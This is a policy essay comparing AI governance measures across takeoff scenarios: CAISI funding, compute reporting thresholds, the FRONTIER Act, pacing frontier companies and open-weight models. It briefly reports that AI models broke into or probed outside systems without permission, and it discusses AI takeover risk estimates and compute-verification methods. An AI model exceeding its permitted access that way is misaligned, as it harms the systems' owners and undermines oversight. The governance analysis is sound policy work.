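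Few people in Washington openly oppose a larger budget for CAISI. FedScoop (2026) quotes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee voted unanimously to put CAISI into law. The bill's sponsor called $20 million a year insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it and admitted that nobody yet knew the right amount. Even if the bill passes, Congress must provide the money separately. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, Congress is still negotiating the 2027 budget, and temporary funding runs out on 11 December.

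### What research would help to build it?

Researchers can support all three parts of state capacity at once.

Researchers could compare how the British and American institutes recruit, and find out which jobs stay vacant because of pay and which because of delays. Governments also need to know when they can safely use borrowed staff. Government Executive (2026) describes the US Tech Force, a programme in which companies such as Meta and Oracle lend employees to the government for a limited time and keep their jobs open. Borrowing staff is much quicker than training new experts, but someone who expects to return to a company may hesitate to report its failings. A short study of conflict-of-interest rules could be useful within months.

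Officials also need help deciding what information to ask for. IFP suggests asking, among other things, how often people review the work of AI researchers and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. Someone has to work out which of these figures would change a decision and how officials can store them safely. Reports of computing power and large training runs are also useful only if somebody can interpret them.

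The main problem with legal authority is writing rules that don't go out of date. Winter and Bullock give the example of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model whose base version apparently cost less than $6 million in its final training run. Legislators would have needed a new bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update which models a law covers, and they favour "if-then" rules that take effect only when a stated danger appears. Legal researchers can draft these rules in advance and check how much power a legislature may lawfully delegate.

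The forecasts of November 2026 change this assessment. If AI automates research in 2027, an institute that hires its 184th employee in 2029 will have missed the crucial period. Borrowed staff, voluntary access to models and a draft bill would help much more in that scenario. If takeoff is slow, the larger institute has years to become useful. A government can start both kinds of work now, and the borrowed experts can help train the permanent staff.

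The camps also want different structures. IFP would make CAISI the central source of AI expertise for the whole government, while Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to spread regulation across many bodies. Expertise helps in either case, but whether to have one powerful office or many smaller ones depends much more on how dangerous a single AI system could become.

### Are the measures really free of regret?

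A no-regret measure has benefits that exceed its costs in every scenario considered. This standard compares a measure with doing nothing, unlike Savage's rule for minimising regret, which compares options with one another. Several measures on the lists fail the standard because their costs exceed their benefits in at least one scenario.

Winter and Bullock defend radical optionality with an expected-value argument. They accept that their measures would be mostly redundant if AI progress stalls, but they think even a 5% chance of improving the transition to transformative AI would justify the money many times over. This is easy to accept at $84 million a year. With a 5% chance of success, the institute would need to produce $1.68 billion of benefit when it succeeds to break even, and single worms on the early internet did billions of dollars of damage. The argument is much weaker for "almost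 unlimited" spending. A programme costing a thousand times as much would need to produce $1.68 trillion, and the money and political effort would have other good uses.

Export controls are a clearer example of a measure that helps in only some scenarios. IFP estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, giving it a lead of about eight months. Tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, together with measures to stop Chinese companies from using the outputs of American models to copy them, might extend the lead to over two years in the best case. American companies could then use more of their computing power for safety without falling behind.

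In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor listed export controls among the nonproliferation policies that governments should reject. They think such policies are hard to enforce and distract governments from building defences. In a milder 2026 essay, they call chip export controls a "modest" intervention over which reasonable people can disagree, but consider them a poor way to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, because publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones.

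The two sides disagree partly about how much a few months matter. In a takeoff that lasts a year, eight extra months could give a company time to test its AI before using it to build the next one, though the company might use them to race ahead instead. Export controls may be a good bet, but they are not a no-regret measure. In a slow takeoff, the lead would matter little, and the controls would still cost American chipmakers sales and encourage China to build its own chip industry.

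IFP's proposals for more electricity and data centres have the opposite problem. They would probably be good for the economy if AI is a normal technology. In a fast takeoff, they would add computing power to the process people are trying to control, and anyone who wants a pause would regret them. IFP replies that the build-out would also strengthen America's position in negotiations, but that helps only if American leaders negotiate.

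Even a measure that both camps accept may not stay useful indefinitely. The joint statement in Asterisk rules out giving current AI systems control of critical systems, but the *AI 2027* camp thinks it may make sense to hand over some important decisions later, after rigorous proof that the AI is safe. A permanent ban would then prevent a worthwhile handover, while a law with a review date could be changed to allow it.

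### Could a capable state do more harm?

A less obvious drawback of state capacity is that somebody may use it badly. Winter and Bullock reply to several versions of this objection.

One objection is that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them and regulate too early. Winter and Bullock answer that an unprepared government may regulate even more clumsily once its officials become alarmed. They also point out that most of their measures, such as hiring experts and testing models, give officials knowledge but not power over companies. The events of 2026 support their first point, since CAISI's weakness didn't prevent the administration from taking the drastic step of restricting Anthropic's models.

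Another objection is that flexible rules take decisions away from elected legislators. Winter and Bullock concede this conflict and would limit what agencies may decide alone. But they expect the outcome to be least democratic if governments fail to prepare, since leaders might then respond to an emergency by secretly taking over AI development.

Winter and Bullock worry most that a government will use its capacity to entrench itself or punish opponents, so they chose not to recommend wider emergency powers. Their example is the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which the government appears to have used powers meant for foreign adversaries against an American company over its position in a contract negotiation. The same powers might be valuable in a real emergency. They suggest that governments should be allowed to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, and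 they favour capacities that protect citizens without making it much easier to threaten them.

These replies are persuasive about testing and hiring, but Winter and Bullock rely heavily on oversight by Congress and the White House, and political control has itself caused trouble at CAISI. Transformer reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the institute's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models. In *CAISI Letter*, Budd (2026), a Republican senator, raised the reported ban with two senior White House officials. If the institute can test models but not publish the results, the president's staff could be the only people who learn what it finds, which is close to the secrecy that both camps fear.

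Congress could reduce this risk by legally protecting CAISI's director from sudden dismissal. It could also require the institute to give congressional committees its full findings and publish them with dangerous details removed. Writing CAISI into law without guaranteeing its independence would help, but it would leave most of the problem unsolved. Researchers who recommend more money for such an institute should also propose these protections.

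Some people would avoid the danger by leaving regulation to private bodies. Winter and Bullock think private auditors and standards should have a large role, but note that the main proposals still need a competent public office to license the private regulators and remove bad ones.

### A test for any proposed measure

A researcher can check whether a measure deserves to be called no-regret by answering four questions in writing:

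- What would it achieve in each scenario, and would it be ready in time?
- What would it cost in each scenario, and who would pay?
- How would a government undo it, and how long would that take?
- Who could abuse it, including a future government that its supporters distrust?

A measure passes if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks in every scenario, even after allowing for likely abuse, and if a government can correct it before a mistake does serious damage. The table gives rough answers for four proposals.

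| Measure | Fast takeoff | AI as normal technology | Reversibility | Possible abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Could expose a hidden danger; cheap | Exposes ordinary misconduct; cheap | A new law can amend it | Employees could leak trade secrets or bring weak lawsuits |
| An $84 million testing institute | Very useful if staffed in time | Helps agencies judge products; some money wasted | Easy to cut, slow to rebuild | Leaders could hide results or use them against a company |
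| Chip export controls | Could buy valuable months | Lost sales and more concentrated markets | Legally easy, but China's new chip factories would remain | Officials could favour certain companies |
| Ten-year federal ban on state AI laws | Removes a source of rules when they may be urgent | Saves companies from conflicting rules | Hard, because Congress passes few laws | Companies could lobby to keep the ban and block federal rules |

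Whistleblower protection passes easily. The testing institute passes if the law guarantees that it can publish its findings, and if its supporters accept a small loss should AI progress stall. Export controls fail because their value depends heavily on the scenario. The ban on state laws fails mainly because it would be hard to reverse. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to remove a version of it from a bill.

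Governance measures should also be judged on more than their financial cost. In their 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan call for stronger justification when measures restrict people before any harm has occurred, burden people who did not cause the harm, or bypass normal democratic procedure. A ban on publishing certain models could do all three, whereas hiring fifty engineers to test those models does none of them.

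Policymakers can easily overestimate how reversible a rule is. The US government eventually lifted most of its restrictions on encryption software, but only after court rulings and executive policy changes. Other rules stay in place after they stop being useful, such as the law on home audio recording that Congress passed in 1992, which personal computers soon made almost irrelevant. A researcher who proposes a new power over AI should therefore write an expiry date into the first draft, so that the power lapses unless legislators vote to keep it.

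## Is reporting of compute and training runs useful whatever happens?

Compute visibility is a government's knowledge of who holds large amounts of AI computing power and what they use it for. Governments mostly try to get it by requiring companies to report. Reporting doesn't stop anyone from doing anything, and only a few companies would have to do it, so there seems to be little to regret in requiring it. Its usefulness may still depend on how AI develops, because most of the rules so far concern single large training runs, which in some scenarios are not the most important thing to watch.

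### What companies report

The developer of a model knows most about it, but cloud companies that rent out chips and exporters that sell them can also report. Depending on the rule, the information includes:

- how many chips a company holds
- which large training runs it plans
- how much computing power it used to train a model
- what its safety tests found
- how it protects its models from theft

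Companies can report before training starts, at fixed intervals, when they release a model or after an accident. The timing matters because training can be quick. For a language model, the usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the short pieces of words that a model reads. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, put the training data of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. A model with 400 billion parameters and that much data needs:

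6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

This is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a third of the 10^26 that American laws use.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations per second, and that it gets 40% of their maximum speed in practice. The cluster does about 3.5 × 10^24 operations a day. It passes the EU threshold in three days, finishes the 400-billion-parameter model in ten or eleven, and passes 10^26 in about 29. If the run starts just after a quarterly report on past activity, officials may not hear of it until two months after it passes the American threshold. Officials get useful warning only if the company has to report its plans.

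### How the rules developed

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest to full compute visibility. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and data centres that could do more than 10^20 operations per second, the theoretical maximum of the 100,000 chips in the example. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule. Every quarter, companies would report any such training runs and clusters to BIS, including those planned within six months, and then answer questions about security and test results.

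Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies did not object to reporting in principle, though OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to change what they would report and how often. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, and BIS abandoned the unfinished rule.

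The order's threshold has lasted longer. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, shows that state laws and a federal draft bill use the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The table compares the main rules and the bill that grew out of that draft.

| Rule | Who must report | What the government receives | What the public sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
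| 2023 executive order and proposed BIS rule | Companies with runs above 10^26 or clusters above 10^20 per second | Planned runs, clusters, security, test results | Nothing | Revoked and abandoned |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models presumed risky above 10^25, or designated by the Commission | Notice within two weeks, serious incidents, compute records on request | Summary of training data | Applies since August 2025 |
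| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10^26, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety incidents, summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework, report on each new model | Applies since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers above 10^26 | Safety incidents within 72 hours | Safety framework | Applies from January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26, with more duties for big spenders | Incidents within 72 hours, summaries of internal risks every three months | Safety framework, model reports, audit summary | Before Congress |

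The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has sponsors from both parties. Its reporting section covers safety in much more detail than the Biden order did, but it doesn't require companies to report how many chips they have or give advance notice of training runs. A company would register its name, address, owners and contact details, and officials would have to learn about its computing power in some other way.

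The bill's prospects are uncertain. In September 2026 it was pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*), and none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee that summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). A Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senators were also debating whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

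Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the newest federal rule. Since 19 November, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. A chip that does 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit is about 750 such chips. At 40% of maximum speed, they would take more than ten years to do 10^26 operations.

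BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round limits on chip shipments by renting chips in third countries. As a by-product, officials will learn from licence applications who rents a lot of computing power. Exporters must also report some sales to American-owned data centres in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but officials won't learn what anyone is training from either the applications or these reports.

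### Reports to government and publication

A company can tell a government office things it could not safely publish, such as the date of its next large training run or the weak points in its security. Publication, though, lets academics, journalists and rival companies check what a company says, at no cost to the government. Winter and Bullock favour using both, but they think most state governments lack the staff and secure systems to handle confidential reports.

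The FRONTIER Act would let a company black out trade secrets or security details in what it publishes, but the company would have to explain why and send the full version to a new under secretary for AI security at the Commerce Department. Congress would receive only a yearly summary of incidents, without company names, starting in January 2028. State attorneys general could request the confidential incident and risk reports, which would help if the federal administration ignored them.

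A rule that relies entirely on confidential reports depends on trusting whoever is in office. The White House has already stopped America's testing institute from publishing its assessments, and it could just as easily keep bad news in company reports secret.

### If progress comes from larger training runs

Advance notice of training runs is most valuable if AI keeps improving mainly because companies train bigger models on more data. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between the resources used to train a model and how well it predicts text. As Caputo explains, regulators can use these laws to estimate roughly how large an advance to expect, and can find the companies involved by tracking scarce chips and electricity.

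A training run ten times as large as the one for the 400-billion-parameter model would take about 104 days on the same cluster. The proposed BIS rule could have required the company to report it up to six months before it began, so officials might have had nine months before it finished to arrange tests and warn banks or hospitals.

Even so, a compute figure is a poor guide to particular abilities. Caputo notes that models sometimes have abilities nobody predicted. An official who knows the size of a run still has to test the model to find out whether it can design a virus or break into a power company.

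### If software drives the takeoff

AI can also improve when people, and increasingly AI systems, find better methods. Testing these methods takes computing power, but no single test has to be large. Over a year, the cluster of 100,000 chips can do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. If the company splits these equally among 1,000 experiments, each uses 1.3 × 10^24, about an eighth of the EU threshold and just over a hundredth of the American one. The company could therefore use over twelve times the American threshold in a year without having to report any run.

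A model built on the results of those experiments may also fall below a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, imagine that a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, which its developer uses to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers could treat the new model as if it were above the threshold because of where its design came from. They would then have to decide whether to do so even if people did much of the work, and whether to treat every later model descended from it the same way.

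Total computing power still matters in this scenario. In the AI Futures Project's model, a shortage limits how much AI can speed up research, so a count of chips would show officials which companies could produce a software-driven takeoff. To see whether one had begun, they would also need to know how each company uses its chips. IFP suggests several figures, including how companies divide computing power among training, other research and serving customers, and how much goes to experiments designed by AI.

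No American law requires companies to report these figures, and IFP advises against a legal duty to publish them. But a duty to report them confidentially would be worth having, because voluntary disclosure is least reliable when a company is pulling ahead of its rivals and has a reason to hide it.

The FRONTIER Act's summaries of internal risks would help, but a government would receive only about four of them in a takeoff that lasted a year. The duty to report incidents within 72 hours is faster, but a company whose AI sped up research tenfold might have no incident to report. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of Congress introduced in June 2026, is a better template for this scenario. According to IFP, it would require a report when an internal model shows, without prompting, that it can materially accelerate AI research.

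Recent accidents also support reporting on internal use. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed in September that their AI models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission. At least one of these incidents happened during a cybersecurity test. Officials could have known the size of every training run without having any warning of these incidents.

### If AI spreads slowly

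If AI spreads slowly, the harm depends mostly on how hospitals, employers and the police use it. A record of training compute would not have revealed the sepsis tool's failures in hospitals. Compute reports would still have modest uses. Electricity planners could see where demand was growing, and several years of flat compute figures would be good evidence against the need for emergency laws.

The main risk in this scenario is that nobody raises the threshold. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million today and the price of computing halves every two years. After ten years the same run would cost about $3 million, and a firm that makes software for hospitals could face duties designed for the richest companies in the world. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that officials with little technical expertise would waste what they have on ordinary models.

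In October 2026 the venture capitalist David Sacks attacked a bill drafted by Anthropic that would set the threshold at 10^25. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his complaint that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point that any fixed threshold would cover more companies over time, but legislators could address this by exempting companies that spend little on AI.

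### If capable models become cheap to train

Thresholds can also be too high. SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Earlier versions had no cost test, and their definition of a covered model was easier to update. Winter and Bullock think legislators probably added the cost test to reassure start-ups.

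The cheap DeepSeek model that appeared a few months later would have fallen below both thresholds. Its base model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula, six FLOP per active parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and a third of the EU's.

Like DeepSeek, OpenAI has built a capable model with relatively little training compute. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, its o3-mini probably took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, yet it matched the larger o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out. Both models do better when given more time to work on a question, which uses computing power that training compute figures leave out.

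Reports that cover whole companies would be somewhat more useful than reports on single training runs. The $6 million figure for DeepSeek's final training run left out earlier experiments, staff and the cost of buying chips, so the company's total spending or its stock of chips would have been a better guide to what it could do. American regulators might have had trouble getting those figures from a Chinese company, though. If dozens of small groups can train dangerous models, governments won't find them all through reporting rules, and will depend more on testing models after release and on defences against attack.

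### Can a threshold keep up?

Letting a regulator update thresholds, as Winter and Bullock propose, works only if the regulator can both raise and lower them. The European Commission can amend its threshold and designate a model that falls below it. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the American thresholds but not lower them, and changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. Only allowing increases would protect small firms if AI spreads slowly, but if models below the thresholds became dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law.

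Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that even an expert regulator could keep a compute threshold useful. Companies now train models partly on text that other models have written, and lawmakers must decide whether to count the computing power that produced it. They must also decide how to treat failed runs and models that keep learning after release. The preamble to the EU's AI Act counts the production of artificial training data. The FRONTIER Act's definition counts later fine-tuning but doesn't mention artificial data, so the same model could have a different total under each. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just below the legal threshold.

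Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead base the rules on companies, for example by covering any firm that spends more than a set amount each year on AI research or computing power. American law already regulates banks and insurers as companies because their products change quickly. They count only five to ten American firms that develop frontier AI, so the rules would burden very few.

The FRONTIER Act bases some duties on spending as well as compute. Its stricter duties begin at $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, and the strictest at $10 billion, with minimum revenues at each level. But these levels apply only to a company that has already trained, or started to train, a model above 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion on automated research but kept every model below that figure would not have to report anything. Congress could close this gap by covering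 companies that pass either the compute threshold or the spending threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the most powerful models of the next few years will probably pass any compute threshold set today. This simpler rule would therefore still cover the largest developers. The gap matters mainly if efficiency improves much faster than companies expand their training runs, as could happen in a software-driven takeoff.

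### False reassurance and leaks

An official who hears of no large runs may conclude that nothing important is happening, even though the company has moved its chips to research. Companies also write the reports themselves. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. Such managers could send the government an accurate count of their chips and a far too optimistic account of the risks.

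Chip counts are easier to check than claims about risk, because chips are physical and expensive, and officials can compare a company's figures with the sales records of manufacturers and exporters. Checking claims about risk requires auditors and whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and forbid them to make the auditor's fee depend on the result. California passed two laws in September 2026 to certify independent evaluators and register AI auditors. That month, the leading companies also promised to use outside auditors in a voluntary agreement with President Trump.

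An unread report can be worse than none, because the company can later say that it told the government. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for doing too little to set up the office that would carry it out. The bill would require the under secretary to review every report from a developer, and the office would need engineers to do that.

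Leaks are a serious danger too. A description of how a company protects its model would be very useful to a thief, and a government office that held several would be an obvious target. OpenAI and Anthropic stressed secure handling in their comments on the BIS rule, and the FRONTIER Act would limit access to staff who need to see the reports. The simplest protection is to collect less. Officials need totals, percentages and test results, but rarely code, training methods or the model itself. They can read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices without keeping copies.

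### The version that earns the name

The table shows how much each kind of report would reveal in the four scenarios.

| Report | Larger runs | Software-driven takeoff | Slow diffusion | Cheap models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned large runs | Months of warning | Very little | Evidence that progress is steady | Little about new developers |
| Chips held | Who could train the next large model | Who could automate research fastest | Where electricity demand will grow | Only the largest companies |
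| How companies divide their chips | How much goes into the next model | Early evidence of automated research | How much customers use AI | Little |
| Internal abilities and incidents | Dangers before release | The most urgent warnings | Faults that may reach products | Useful only if small developers report too |

A requirement to report any single training run above a fixed compute threshold is not a no-regret policy. It would cost little, but if software improvements caused AI to advance very quickly, it could reassure officials without making them better informed.

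A broader version of reporting probably would be useful whatever happens. Companies above a compute or spending threshold would report confidentially every quarter on their chips, how they use them and the training runs they plan. They would also report within days if an internal model caused a serious incident or began to speed up research substantially. They would publish their safety frameworks and a summary of their audits. The regulator could raise or lower the thresholds, and no company would need permission to train a model.

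This would cost more than an occasional email, but the extra cost would be small for companies of this size. A developer at the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion level spends about $333 million a year on AI. Five full-time employees at $350,000 each would cost it $1.75 million a year, or about 0.5% of that spending. Ten such companies would spend $17.5 million a year in total, and the government would also have to pay its staff.

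Reporting compute and training runs would be least useful if capable models became cheap to train, because the reports would then miss many of the developers that matter. It would still be useful as long as the largest companies kept building some of the most capable models and governments did not treat reporting as a substitute for testing other developers' models.

Legislators could also undermine a good reporting rule by combining it with a ban on similar state rules. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier AI. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, as examples of such state laws. If Congress passed the bill but did not fund the new federal office, the country could lose the reports that California already receives and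 get very little in return. Congress could avoid this by leaving the state laws in force until the federal office has enough staff to read companies' reports.

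## Which research pays off only if one scenario comes true?

A bet is research that is useful mainly if one premise is true. In AI governance, people who expect a fast takeoff mostly bet on plans for slowing companies down at short notice, while people who expect a slow one mostly bet on spreading AI's benefits and helping the workers it displaces. If the premise is wrong, the researchers will have wasted some of their time. Governments that have already acted on the research can lose much more, because several of these policies do real damage in the wrong scenario.

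### Slowing AI companies during a fast takeoff

In July 2026, AI company employees, including senior executives, asked the US government for tools to pace automated AI research, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). About a week later, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options that the government could enforce at home.

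| Option | What companies would have to do | What researchers still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve outside customers | How to stop companies from stockpiling training data for later |
| Minimum shares | Use at least 70% of computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish | How to check the shares, and what companies may keep secret |
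| Older models only | Do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months ago | How to tell whether a model is doing AI research |
| Risk limit | Keep the estimated risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control below a set level, such as 1% a month | How to estimate the risk well enough to enforce a limit |

Under the minimum shares, a company with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 for customers and 25,000 for open safety research, leaving 5,000 to make its AI more capable. Inspectors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so the plan relies on companies publishing their results. A company that secretly used its safety chips to improve its products would fund the work alone and then have to share the results with its rivals. In the group's model, some safety research would speed up AI anyway, by about as much as another 5,000 chips would.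 The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the arrangement worked.

Companies could also cheat through their customers, for example by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the company's model and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would ban companies from buying such data or training on their customers' data, and would place auditors inside the companies to check compliance.

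The group thinks a risk limit would be the best option if done well, but it also needs the most research. In its example, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of AI takeover, and regulation cuts that risk to 40%. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. If regulation stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the monthly limit for each company would have to be closer to 0.6%. Nobody can yet estimate one company's risk that precisely, and a government could pressure the assessors into punishing a company it disliked.

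The most common objection is about China. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* quotes an economist who asks why China would wait if American companies slowed down. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. By that estimate, the United States could slow down for about a year at most without a deal.

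### What this bet needs now, and what would survive a slow takeoff

Governments would probably have to improvise at the start of a slowdown. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the likely start to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when about fifteen people made the main decisions in thirteen days. By contrast, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to bring into force. The post estimates that fewer than 100 people work full time on verifying what AI companies do, and that a first deal could multiply that number by a hundred or more. It therefore recommends concentrating on what inspectors could use immediately, such as satellite images, chip sales records and inspection rules, and leaving elaborate technology until later.

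Some researchers are already working on the more elaborate tools. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposes devices that record a data centre's network traffic. Inspectors would then rerun some of the work on computers they trust to check that the company did what it declared. The AI Futures Project wants this kind of equipment soon, because auditors inside companies might be enough for an American rule but not for a deal with China.

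Putting the simple tools first makes sense if the crisis could come in 2027. But extra money can't always make up for a late start on hardware, so a small team should probably keep working on hardware now. The group also wants companies to try a safety share of 5–20% now, before anyone has to enforce one in an emergency.

If progress slows, most of the detailed drafting will go out of date, as the forecasts of narrow AI did before 2023. Some of the skills and research would still be useful. An auditor who can check how a company divides its chips can also check its compute reports, and published safety research helps with today's models. The work is also cheap. A hundred researchers at $350,000 each cost $35 million a year, so with a 20% chance of a fast takeoff, they would need to produce $175 million of benefit a year in that scenario to break even.

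If AI advances slowly, adopting the policy would do much more harm than researching it. In *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post about a longer proposal by the same group, Scott Alexander says that if AI brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he is "wrong about everything" and the plan hardly matters. A reader asked what the downsides would be if progress turned out slower than expected. Alexander is right that the plan would hardly matter if nobody used it. But if a government imposed the 70% and 25% shares for years without good reason, it would hold back medicines and other useful technology for very little gain in safety.

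If progress is slow, the rule about older models would do less harm, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one. IFP would also limit the harm by applying restrictions only after automated research passes a danger threshold. Companies would then move chips and staff into safety or into spreading existing AI.

### Preparing for decades of gradual change

On the normal technology view, governments can do a great deal to help people use AI well. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor point to a US law from 2000 that helped online commerce grow by making electronic signatures valid. Clear rules for small drones, issued in 2016, had a similar effect. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend worker training, open government data and a more reliable electricity grid, all of which become more valuable as automation spreads. Researchers could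 find out which legal doubts keep hospitals or schools from using AI, and which of those doubts are justified.

The table shows how this and related work would fare if AI research were automated in 2027.

| Work | If AI spreads slowly | If AI research is automated in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing legal obstacles to AI use | Brings the benefits forward by years | Little value, unless governments slow development |
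| Competition law | Lower prices and less dependence on a few companies | Mostly too slow |
| Support for open models | Cheap access and more outside research | Possibly harmful |
| Retraining workers | Helps people move as jobs change | May prepare people for jobs that soon disappear |
| Income support and taxes on AI companies | Compensates people who lose work | More valuable, if governments can start payments quickly |
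| New university courses | A steady supply of experts | The first graduates arrive too late |

Competition law, for example, takes years to have an effect. The US government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020, and a judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law. A case that began today and went at the same speed would reach a ruling in autumn 2030. Competition research could still help in 2027 if it covered how officials can stop one company from taking over the others during an emergency, but few competition scholars are working on that question.

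Work on diffusion has better prospects than its place in the table suggests. If a government made companies use 70% of their computing power to serve customers, society would suddenly have far more AI to use and more time to adopt it. People who knew how to introduce AI safely in hospitals would be in demand. The two camps that signed the Asterisk statement also agree that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders learn to use it against cyberattacks.

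Research on labour should be split in the same way. Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* argues that existing AI is capable enough to change labour markets fundamentally, so some of this research will be useful even if progress stops. Retraining will not stay useful for as long. *The future will be weirder than that*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that teaching people to use AI will become entirely irrelevant after AGI. Systems for paying people an income do not depend on which jobs survive. In Alexander's scenario, the US government introduces a payment of $25,000 per person in 2033, and it would need tax rules and a payment system ready by then.

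A two-year university course that admits its first students in September 2027 will produce no graduates until 2029. To prepare for an early AI takeoff, its teachers could first offer the material as a six-week course for officials. The short course would have less depth, but some officials would finish it before the takeoff.

### Should governments limit who can hold powerful AI?

In the cases so far, guessing the wrong scenario mostly wastes work. But a policy on open-weight models that protects people in one scenario can endanger them in another. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone can run and change the models.

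Narayanan and Kapoor oppose limits on who can have such models. They fear that attackers could exploit a flaw shared by many products, as worms exploited flaws in Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Under such limits, only employees of a few companies would have the access needed for serious safety research. A society that relied on keeping AI scarce would be badly prepared if somebody stole a model. Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that controlling models may take government money and attention that should go to repairing weak computer systems.

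Much of the industry agrees. Well over a hundred organisations, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They warn that closed models create "single points of failure" and argue that defenders need AI as good as the attackers'. But they accept that nobody can recall a released model and that modified copies are hard to trace.

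That last point matters most to opponents of open models. A developer can switch off a closed model if testers find that it helps people make weapons, but can only warn people about an open one. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also doubts that wide access favours defenders in biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. An open model that could improve itself would be worse still, because no government could find and stop every copy.

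Both sides have commercial interests that match their arguments. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Nvidia sells the chips people need to run open ones. But Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to pass safety tests before release, and he does not want a ban on open models.

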